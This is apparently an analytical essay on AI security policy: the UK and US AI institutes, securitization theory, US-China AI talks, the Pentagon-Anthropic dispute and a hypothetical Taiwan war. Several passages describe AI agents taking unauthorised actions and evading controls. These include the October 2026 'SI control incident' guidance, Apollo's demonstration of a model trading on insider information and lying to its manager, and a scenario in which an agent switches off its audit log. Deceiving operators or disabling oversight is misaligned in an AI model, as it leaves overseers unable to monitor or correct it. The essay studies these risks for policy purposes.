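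There is also some evidence of results. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that safeguards had improved, although vulnerabilities remained and protection varied widely between developers. The institute deserves some credit, because companies have acknowledged weaknesses it found, but the companies also had their own reasons to fix them.

### What the two bodies have kept

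The published work of the two bodies covers the main categories of risk very unevenly:

| Risk | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Central: cyber, chemistry and biology tests | Central: hacking, hijacking and chemistry tests |
| Loss of control | Tests, and grants for alignment research | Joint guidance in October 2026 |
| Discrimination | Tests before the renaming, then none | Not among its listed tasks |
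| Labour | No chapter in the trends report | Not among its listed tasks |
| Information harms | Persuasion, political information, synthetic voices | Chinese party narratives |

Loss of control is firmly part of the British work. The trends report has a chapter on it, which found that models were improving at some of the skills they would need to copy themselves, but that there was no evidence at the time of spontaneous harmful behaviour. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute had raised the Alignment Project's funding to £27 million with help from new partners.

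The two bodies approach information harms differently. The British institute studied how people use AI for political information and emotional support, and began a project with ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, on the "security and societal implications" of voice AI. None of this work depends on there being a foreign enemy. The American center's best-known work on the subject, by contrast, measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims.

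But the center has worked on more than the dangers Lutnick listed when he renamed it. NIST (2026) published a report based on three workshops the center held in 2025 on monitoring AI systems already in use. Such monitoring can reveal ordinary malfunctions as well as attacks.

Of these risks, discrimination has fared worst, at least in Britain, where the institute had tested for it before Kyle set the subject aside. But security work can include it. At a NIST workshop in May 2026, In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, listed discrimination among the unintentional failures of AI. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) counts as an incident any undesirable behaviour by an AI system that harms people or property.

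Discrimination is hard to treat as an incident. When the British institute's testers asked a model for career advice, no single answer was obviously wrong, and the bias showed only when they compared many answers to richer and poorer teenagers. An incident team would want to know when the problem began and how to contain it, but both are hard to determine when the problem is a slight disadvantage spread over thousands of conversations.

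Job loss from AI is also gradual, but the security label is a weaker explanation for its absence. The British government funds a separate AI Economics Institute, and labour-market research needs economists more than people who can break a model's safeguards.

### Agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026 the American center, the NSA and CISA published guidance on AI agents that take unrequested actions. The guidance shows that loss of control can enter a security agenda even if the agenda's list of "demonstrable risks" had not included it.

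The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident", where "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the definition requires an agent to take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's rules or controls, whether these limit the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates in the AI system itself.

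The definition leaves out cases in which an attacker gives the agent its instructions, although officials at two security agencies helped develop it and security usually implies an adversary. The agencies would treat it as a control incident if an AI agent emptied a bank account unprompted, but not if the agent was obeying a command that a criminal had hidden in an email.

The guidance still takes its form from cybersecurity. According to ExecutiveGov, it has five phases (preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting) and draws on NIST's existing framework for handling cyber incidents. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces that framework to 1991. While the center was still called CAISI, it had also asked the public about the security of AI agents. The request concentrated on hijacking, backdoors and other ways attackers could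 exploit the agents, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices*.

The timing seems to support the view that officials take loss of control seriously only once it looks like hacking. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had urged governments to plan for such emergencies more than a year earlier, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, but the guidance came only after a run of break-ins. Four companies disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, about half of which reached outsiders, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Its writer, an executive at a security company, complains that the guidance is mainly for developers and offers little to the organisations their agents break into.

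But American officials had begun to look beyond hacking before those disclosures. In slides on 14 May, NIST and the center divided AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm caused by misuse or malfunction. That month, CISA, the NSA and allied agencies also published a guide to AI agents that listed "behavioral misalignment" as a cybersecurity risk, according to TechNation. The break-ins probably did make the October guidance more urgent.

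The definition also covers more than hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, contacts outsiders or makes unauthorised financial transactions. In Apollo's demonstration, a model traded on an insider tip and then denied it to its "manager". That would arguably qualify if the trades had been real, even though the model didn't break into a computer.

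American security agencies have therefore accepted a fairly broad idea of loss of control, as long as it takes the form of an incident. Cyber incidents remain the easiest for them to handle. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a new edition of its handbook, with one part on cyberattacks against AI systems and only a "possible" second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Britain had less need for this incident model because its institute worked on loss of control from the start.

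Some forms of loss of control might never produce an incident. The British institute's directors warned that companies may increasingly leave the checking of new models to other AI systems. Those systems could all do what the company asked, stay within their permissions and miss the same error, and there would be nothing to report under the October definition.

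## Does it matter whether the nation or humanity is to be protected?

An AI system that escaped its developers' control could do damage far beyond the country that built it. Governments might try to protect their own citizens or work with rivals to protect everybody, and these aims can lead to opposite policies. A government that puts the nation first may hurry to build more capable AI before a rival does, while one that puts humanity first may propose that both countries wait.

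### Security above the state

In "Macrosecuritisation and Security Constellations" (2009), Buzan and Wæver studied appeals to protect something larger than the state. In a macrosecuritization, people come to accept that humanity, a civilization or another group larger than the state may not survive. A strong macrosecuritization also organizes smaller conflicts. During the Cold War, governments on both sides treated coups and civil wars in distant countries as parts of one struggle between communism and the "free world". Each side claimed to act for all mankind and saw the other as the danger, so appealing to something larger than the nation did not make them cooperate.

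Humanity is also hard to rally. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises the article's argument that states and civilizations are more persistent objects of protection than humanity. It suggests that this may be because a nation, unlike humanity, has a clearly defined "other", which strengthens its members' sense of identity.

### Sears's explanation of failure

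The political scientist Nathan Sears nevertheless argued in *Existential Security* (2020) that governments should centre security policy on the survival of humankind, and warned that a national-security approach could make threats to humanity worse. He tested this idea against history in his University of Toronto doctoral thesis, "Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure" (2023). According to Global Policy's *Two meetings*, he presented the finished theory at a conference in Montréal on the last day of his life, so others have had to defend it.

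Sears examined ten attempts to persuade states that something threatened everyone. Four were about nuclear weapons: the control of atomic energy, the spread of the weapons, the "nuclear winter" that might follow their use, and a general ban on them. The others were about biological weapons, the ozone hole, global warming, the later "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI. He studied three cases in detail and the rest more briefly. In each, he asked whether a credible speaker had described a threat to humanity's existence and offered a way out, and whether states had done enough in response to reduce the danger. If they had not, he counted the macrosecuritization as a failure.

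The great powers matter most in his account because they are both the main speakers and the main audience. In every major failure, he found the threat described in two competing ways, as a technology or environmental change that endangered everybody and called for restraint, and as a rival that endangered the nation and called for strength. When the description of a national threat prevailed, the great powers could not agree on joint action. He counted the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

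The ozone hole is probably the clearest success, but the gases that caused it, like HIV, were useless as weapons. That may have made the hole easier to describe as everyone's problem. If so, the military value of a technology explains both the language governments use and whether they cooperate, and the language affects cooperation less than Sears thought.

### The control of atomic energy, 1946

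The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission on atomic energy to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Only the United States had the bomb. Many of the scientists who had built it argued that no country would be safe for long in an atomic arms race.

In March a panel of American advisers, whose most influential member was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The panel did not think inspectors alone could police national plants, because a government could turn a civilian programme to military use. If only the authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a clear violation. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory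 would alert the others without gaining a monopoly.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. On 14 June Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that Lewis-Jones uses as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*. Baruch had amended the advisers' plan so that countries that broke the rules would be punished and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

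Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Under his plan, which kept the veto, states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, then work out controls.

Baruch and Gromyko each claimed that his plan would protect humanity, but each asked the other side to take the first risk. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans kept their bombs. Gromyko wanted the Americans to destroy theirs before they could check whether the Soviet Union was building any.

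Meanwhile, both governments prepared for the talks to fail. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and on 1 August Truman signed a law that stopped officials sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, a partner in the wartime bomb project. In late December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

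The story fits Sears's thesis, since each power feared falling behind more than it feared the arms race. But it doesn't show that the national-security language caused the failure, because rivalry could have produced both. Stalin may have wanted a bomb however anyone described it, and neither side had a good way to check the other's promises.

The history of biological weapons also complicates the thesis. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first dismantled their programmes because they judged this to be in their own interest, and negotiated a treaty later. Here, national security led towards an agreement that served everyone. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, so the treaty is a doubtful success on any theory.

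### Aschenbrenner and Futerman

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI investment firm, published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected that within a few years AI systems could do the work of AI researchers. Companies could then run vast numbers of them, make years of progress in months and build superintelligence. He thought superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.

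Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to reach superintelligence first and to guard its models much better. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal the weights of a model that could automate AI research, just before progress accelerated sharply. He expected the government to take charge through a national project, which he compared to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb.

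He also made an argument about safety. He believed researchers could probably solve the problem of controlling such systems, perhaps within months, but only if they had that time. A country one or two years ahead could pause for six months during the most dangerous period, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He suggested that once the United States was clearly going to win, it could offer China a deal to share the benefits.

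Gideon Futerman, who studies risks to humanity's survival, answered a few weeks later. He used Sears's thesis to argue that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed only to describe. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity". Such counts are weak evidence, because anyone trying to persuade officials in Washington would mention national security often.

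Futerman's arguments about the consequences are stronger. He doubted that a government would use its lead to proceed cautiously once it had defined that lead as a matter of survival. Americans kept building the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and in the late 1950s they feared a "missile gap" that didn't exist. If superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to attack first. Futerman also found the essay's case against a pause circular, because it cited the race to rule out a pause, then cited the impossibility of a pause to justify the race.

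Some people who replied to Futerman agreed that Aschenbrenner had dismissed the alternatives too quickly, but they didn't think this made the alternatives right. One objection was that a few historical cases prove little about a technology as unusual as AI. Another concerned Futerman's use of definitions. Sears defines macrosecuritization failure partly as a failure to deal with the threat, so such failure leaves people in danger by definition. But only evidence can show whether national-security language causes the failure. Futerman conceded that he had put the point badly.

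The most practical objection was that cooperation might be impossible. One respondent thought political resistance to sensible rules was so strong that only national-security officials seemed able to win Republicans over. Futerman shared some of this pessimism about a second Trump administration, but replied that standards, testing and legal duties on developers belong to ordinary politics and don't need an emergency of either kind.

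The objection about small numbers also applies to Aschenbrenner, who relies heavily on a single precedent, the atomic bomb. That precedent is awkward for his proposed deal with China, because in 1946 the United States made an offer from a position of strength, and the Soviet Union refused it and built a bomb. He could answer that superintelligence would be far more decisive than the few bombs the Americans had then. But a more decisive lead would also give a rival more to fear from waiting to see what terms it will get. Even Lewis-Jones, who calls for more research on a plan for global nuclear control in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity's Survival*, describes its prospects as marginal.

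### Who speaks for humanity?

Humanity, Futerman's preferred referent object, also has dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's 2020 article by asking who would decide what humanity is and what its protection requires. States and empires have used violence in the name of humanity and civilization, often against people they did not count as fully human. Since no world government exists, the states and security officials who already have the most power would probably be responsible for saving humanity, and they might confuse their own interests with everyone's.

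As an extreme example, Hobson and Corry cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" (2019). Bostrom considered whether a future invention could let a small group destroy civilization, and suggested that preventing this might require surveillance of everybody. Such surveillance would extend the endless watchfulness that critics of riskification fear to the whole planet.

The events of 1946 show why the warning matters. Baruch spoke for mankind, but to Moscow his plan could look like an American project, with inspectors inside the Soviet Union, no veto and a pro-American majority on the commission. The plan may still have been sincere, since a proposal can honestly aim to save humanity and also favour whoever drafts it.

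Hobson and Corry give few details of what they would do instead, and their warning does not make a shared danger less real. The warning is mainly a reason to ask the same questions about consent and limits for any global scheme as for a national emergency.

### Two objects and two kinds of danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells combine the choice between nation and humanity with Corry's distinction between threats and risks. In their study, published in the Colombian journal *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, they analysed 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, experts and the press. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and looked at which codes appeared together. Some of their examples fit into a table:

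| What needs protection | Threat to defeat | Risk to manage |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | National Security Commission on AI, 2019; Aschenbrenner's essay | President Biden's executive order, 2023 |
| Humanity | Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, 2023 | Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety |

The two government documents differ greatly. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of the codings in the security commission's report and 1.60% in Biden's order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32%, respectively. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Most of the expert texts treated humanity as the thing in danger. Two of the 25 texts did not use security language in either sense.

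The study argues that protecting a nation sometimes protects everyone else as well. If a government fears AI-designed germs, it may order developers to limit what their models reveal about biology, or make companies screen orders for dangerous DNA. If it fears Chinese spies, it may make developers guard their models' weights, which also keeps them from terrorists. In other cases the two aims conflict, as when a government militarises AI, neglects safety to stay ahead or, at the extreme, bombs a rival's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on the referent object than on how people describe the threat and respond to it.

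For the long term, they recommend managing AI as a risk through ordinary regulation, like that for medicines and aircraft, and cooperating with other countries. They think a rule requiring developers to report their test results needs no securitization.

The recommendation is sensible, but it doesn't follow directly from the evidence. The study uses texts that its authors chose and coded, and much of its comparison of government language rests on a handful of documents. Its word counts show how officials talk, but they can't show which kind of talk leads to safer AI. The authors also thank Futerman for his comments, so the study is not entirely independent support for his view.

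### Winning first and regulating later

Ordinary regulation is hard to pass when politicians believe it will make their country lose the AI race. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and sums it up as "win first, tidy up later". He argues that once politicians equate leadership in AI with national survival, a choice with several reasonable answers becomes a test of loyalty in which only one answer looks patriotic.

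Abiri's American examples come from both politicians and companies. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European rules. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that state laws on AI could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override them. Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where President Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to seize the "high ground" in AI. The final regulations on generative AI in 2023 dropped the draft's general licensing requirement. But fear of losing the race did not stop Beijing from keeping the rules it cared about most, which were security assessments and tight control of content.

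Abiri then argues that, even on its own terms, the case for the sacrifice works only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and a lead gained without rules makes the country safer. He doubts all three. On the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. CAISI later estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, which suggests a more comfortable lead but still a short one. Aschenbrenner could reply that eight months is a long lead if the decisive period lasts less than a year, so the two men disagree mainly about how fast AI will advance.

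The evidence that rules do little harm to innovation is weaker, because much of it comes from environmental regulation. A rule that helped the car industry might slow AI development.

Abiri's account is also incomplete, given the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline. The government restrained a leading developer despite the talk of national security. But that talk had made general rules, which a legislature debates and companies can read in advance, harder to defend than sudden orders from the executive.

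### The US-China dialogue

The governments with the most advanced AI industries began to talk about shared dangers while this race continued. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should help keep the strongest models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When the two presidents met in Washington in September, they agreed on another round of talks by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

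The two governments used different names for the dialogue. The White House called it the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" his new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, kept calling it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence.

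The difference in purpose may matter more than the name. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Guo described the talks as a route to "global AI for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Bessent's narrower topics were uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China's language comes closer to treating humanity as the referent object. Hobson and Corry's warning applies here, because China is behind in advanced chips and has its own reasons to prefer UN rules to American leadership.

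By 10 November Bessent was describing the dialogue as established. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The American center and its counterparts do this kind of evaluation and testing, though he did not say who would conduct the exchange.

Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent's Treasury had helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore working both to cooperate with China on the dangers of AI and to slow China's progress in building it.

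Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. According to the Chinese state news agency, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. Trump told *Fox News* that both leaders wanted regulations, but in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

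These events test Sears's thesis harder than a refusal to talk would have. Both governments treat AI as a national contest, yet they still found dangers worth discussing. Neither wants a criminal group to have a model that designs germs, or an agent from the other country loose in its hospitals. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe this overlap between national and common interests. But a warning system commits its members to far less than Baruch's plan would have. It resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which helped them avoid misunderstandings but left them free to build more missiles. Sears would hardly have called that a sufficient response to a threat to humanity. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the modest results of September might be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident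 channel*.

The channel also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree on which ones to share. Because the American guidance from October is voluntary, the US government might be unable to warn China about a runaway agent if the company responsible did not report it.

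## What would a war change?

The talks between Washington and Beijing are premised on the two countries staying at peace. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and the conflict was still unresolved at the end of November, despite a ceasefire from April to July. Iran is not a rival to the United States in AI, but the war provides some evidence of how fighting affects a government's willingness to accept limits on the technology. Most of that evidence comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

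### Two limits on Claude

The Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted on access to the model for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it gave up every restriction during the talks except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

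On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth wrote to senior officials that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints", according to the law firm Jones Walker. His concern was reasonable, because commanders don't want a supplier to decide during a campaign which orders its product will follow. Anthropic could answer that it sold a product with stated limits and that the Pentagon was free to buy another.

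The government did much more than buy another company's AI model. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. In early March Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which stopped defence contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

Anthropic won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" and that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin noted that officials had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic and were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work, which gives little reason to think they feared sabotage.

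Anthropic lost in Washington, where the court of appeals upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the military considered necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

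The majority's reasoning could apply to many companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it. Every developer trains its own models, and most update them. In its petition, Anthropic complains that a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" now covers practically any government contractor.

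Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court, which had not yet decided, would probably agree to rehear the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. By then the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, though the ruling left other federal agencies free to use them.

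### Hours before the bombing

The quarrel began months before the war, so the war did not cause it. But Trump issued his order against Claude only hours before the first strikes on Iran, and Hegseth made the formal designation within the first week of fighting.

*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command still relied on Claude during the strikes for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Claude was so deeply built into the Pentagon's systems that removing it would take months. This dependence helps explain why Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto. It also makes the claim that the supplier was an urgent danger harder to believe, since commanders trusted its product to identify targets.

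The war had its clearest effect in court. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They accepted that Anthropic's financial losses could be irreparable, but described them as a "relatively contained" harm to "a single private company" (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation*, 2026). They weighed that harm against the burden of making the armed forces keep an unwanted supplier "in the middle of a significant ongoing military conflict" (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

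The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire at almost the same time. The judges could not have known that it would last three months or that fighting would resume in July, so they had some reason to treat the conflict as continuing. Still, an argument based on war does not immediately lose its force when the fighting stops.

Even in wartime, a security claim doesn't persuade every judge. Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August, during the same war, and Henderson dissented from the Washington panel's final ruling in September. The disagreement between the two courts shows that judges were still willing to examine a security claim during a war, but not how much the war mattered, because the courts were applying different laws.

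### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June, three days after his order on frontier models, Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets rules for the government's military and intelligence use of AI. The memorandum directs agencies to obtain the most advanced models "without delay" and to test them. The systems must be reliable and robust, meaning they keep working outside the conditions their designers expected. They must also be steerable and controllable, so that people can set their objectives, monitor them and correct them.

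Testing under the memorandum is compulsory, unlike the review of commercial models that Trump had set up that week. The Pentagon, through the director of the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days to write standard testing methods. Agencies were also to plan a test range for national-security uses of AI, if Congress paid for it. But the memorandum sets no minimum test and names nobody who can stop a system that fails testing.

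Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no "commercial entity or adversary" may be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the forces depend on. An agency head can waive the contract rule for up to a year, for example to let a company take part in testing, but must report the waiver to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

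The ban on off-switches makes sense because a soldier whose equipment stops working in a firefight is in danger whether an enemy or a supplier switched it off. But the ban can also prevent a useful precaution. If a developer learns after delivery that its model deceives its operators, it cannot withdraw the model on its own authority. It can warn the government and ask permission to repair the model, but much then depends on how quickly the government answers.

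Readers of the memorandum disagreed about whether it adds or removes restraints on AI. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the testing duties among several new restraints. EPIC, an American privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Both have a point, because the tests mainly protect troops from defective tools and do much less to protect the people the troops use them on.

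Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, make a more useful criticism in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where they assess the memorandum separately. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, notes that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, whereas Trump brings testing inside the security agencies. (The memorandum mentions neither NIST nor the center, and the commerce secretary is not among the fifteen officials it addresses.) Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open whether developers, the executive, courts or Congress should decide what the military may do with AI. Horowitz, who worked on new technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He doubts whether anyone will trust this White House to follow its own rules on accountability.

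Trump signed the memorandum during the ceasefire, and it never mentions Iran. Its main cause seems to be the quarrel with Anthropic. The war may have strengthened the case for the memorandum by showing how much the military relied on one company's model.

### How war changes a securitizing move

In peacetime, a minister who wants exceptional powers has to persuade an audience that the danger is real, but once a war begins, the audience can already see it. The Copenhagen School's 1998 book describes some securitizations as institutionalized, meaning that nobody has to argue the case again each time. An official who wants to skip a safety test during a war can therefore say that the fleet urgently needs the software, without having to claim that AI threatens the nation.

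War also narrows what people are trying to protect. The memorandum justifies its ban on off-switches by the need "to protect American warfighters". That aim is legitimate but much smaller than protecting the public, let alone humanity. A tester who warns that a model might one day escape human control may be right, but the commander is worried about a different danger.

Exceptions can become routine through precedent. In Anthropic's case, the majority treated the Pentagon's procedural lapses as harmless because following the procedure would not have changed Hegseth's decision. If that reasoning stands, another official who skips procedure in a hurry can rely on it. The designation also comes much closer to meeting Salter's test of new executive powers than either institute's new name does. Congress had already passed the law Hegseth used, but the court's reading lets him apply it to an American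 company that intended no harm.

A war would change the consequences of delay most of all. In peacetime, a month of extra testing may cost a company a month's sales, but in war officials can measure the delay in ships and lives lost. Hegseth had put speed first even before the attack on Iran, so a war would change his Pentagon less than it would change a more cautious one. But armed forces have learned many times that unreliable weapons also lead to lost lives.

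### Two predictions

War might make governments pay for testing and insist on it, as optimists predict, but the change could be slow. The American navy entered the Second World War with a torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had barely tested with live warheads, partly to save money. When submarine crews reported that it passed under its targets or failed to explode, the navy's weapons bureau at first blamed the crews. In June 1942 Charles Lockwood, the admiral commanding submarines in the south-west Pacific, had his men fire torpedoes through a fishing net off Australia, and the holes showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. The navy didn't fix the last major fault until autumn 1943.

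War made the navy test its weapons properly, because crews were risking their lives to fire ones that did not work. An AI system that sent ammunition to the wrong port would draw similar attention. The prediction that war improves testing is weaker for faults that users don't notice. If a model worked well for the fleet while its copies elsewhere evaded their safeguards, admirals would have no similar reason to test it.

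The pessimistic prediction is that a government at war would move testers to military tasks and treat caution as disloyalty. Anthropic's experience is evidence that officials can treat caution as disloyalty even before a war begins. Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, although it had sold Claude to the armed forces and dropped all but two of its limits. One of the two it kept resembled the human control of military AI that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed on in November.

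Anthropic also had ways to defend itself that a public servant lacks. It could afford to lose a contract worth about $200 million and to sue in two courts. According to Jones Walker, the judges' April order cited signs that the dispute had made Claude more popular with the public, and they took this as evidence that the designation had not frightened the company into silence. A tester at the center who delays a weapons programme has no customers to support her, and her employer may give her other work.

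Both predictions could come true. A government might pay for far more testing of whether AI works while punishing people who ask whether it should use AI at all.

### A hypothetical war over Taiwan

In a hypothetical scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2028 and the United States goes to war to break the blockade. The center's budget then triples to $30 million from its actual 2026 allocation of $10 million.

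Before the war, the center spends 30% of its $10 million budget, or $3 million, on loss of control. The budget then triples to $30 million, so by the break-even rule, funding for that work rises only if it gets more than 10% of the new total. But the Pentagon wants to know what Chinese models can do and whether its own targeting software is sound, so loss of control gets only 8%, or $2.4 million, a fifth less than before.

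The center may also be able to do less than its budget implies. It can't hire three times as many skilled testers in a few weeks, especially if the armed forces and the companies want the same people. So the urgent military work would probably fall to the existing staff, including those who had been studying loss of control. Computing power could run short too, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and the war would cut off the supply.

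Suppose the remaining staff test an AI agent that allocates missiles to ships. In one trial out of 300, the agent switches off the log that lets officers review its decisions, because keeping the log slows it down. In peacetime, the center might tell the developer and, once the fault was repaired, publish a description so that other companies could check their own agents.

During the war, the report goes to the Pentagon and the NSA. They have a good reason to keep it secret, since Chinese hackers could try to trigger the fault. But hospitals and ports use agents built on the same model, and their managers aren't told about the fault. Nor are researchers who might have found that it was ten times as common in longer tasks.

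The center can't delay the deployment, because it has no power over the Pentagon. The developer can't withdraw the agent without the government's approval. It might also worry that repeated objections would look like the "pattern of conduct" that ends contracts, although it could reply that the memorandum itself requires controllable systems. The officer in charge has the authority to wait, but he accepts the risk because his ships need missiles and the fault appears in only one trial in 300. The people who understand the fault best have no authority to act on it, and the war has left them with less money to study it.

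Much of this reverses if the fault appears in the first week, when the agent sends a shipload of missiles to the wrong port and officers find that the log is blank. The commander then has the same motive as Lockwood. He asks the center to examine every agent in the supply system and refuses to use any that it has not passed. Work on loss of control gets 20% of the budget, or $6 million, twice the pre-war sum, and the testers can delay a deployment because the commander wants them to.

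Even in this better version, the center would study faults that hurt the war effort and give little attention to the British directors' worry about leaving AI systems to check other AI systems. The testers would also keep their authority only as long as the commander found it useful.

### Britain as an ally

Britain would face different pressures. It took a limited part in the early defence of the Gulf, where an RAF fighter shot down an Iranian drone heading for Qatar, but it did not join the American campaign as a belligerent. The institute kept publishing, including its May report on loss of control. This is mildly encouraging at best, since the institute had to do little for the war.

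If Britain stayed out of a war over Taiwan, the institute could keep its mandate and still have little to test. The strongest models belong to American companies, and Google owns DeepMind, the best-known laboratory in Britain. The White House held up the institute's access for 17 days in September 2026. An American government at war with China might treat an unreleased model as a military asset and refuse access for much longer. It could do this without a new law by using export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June.

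If Britain joined the war, its testers might regain access through military and intelligence channels, but they would have to follow their partner's rules. Intelligence services normally need the consent of the country that supplied a secret before they pass it on, so the institute could learn of a fault in an American model and be unable to warn British hospitals.

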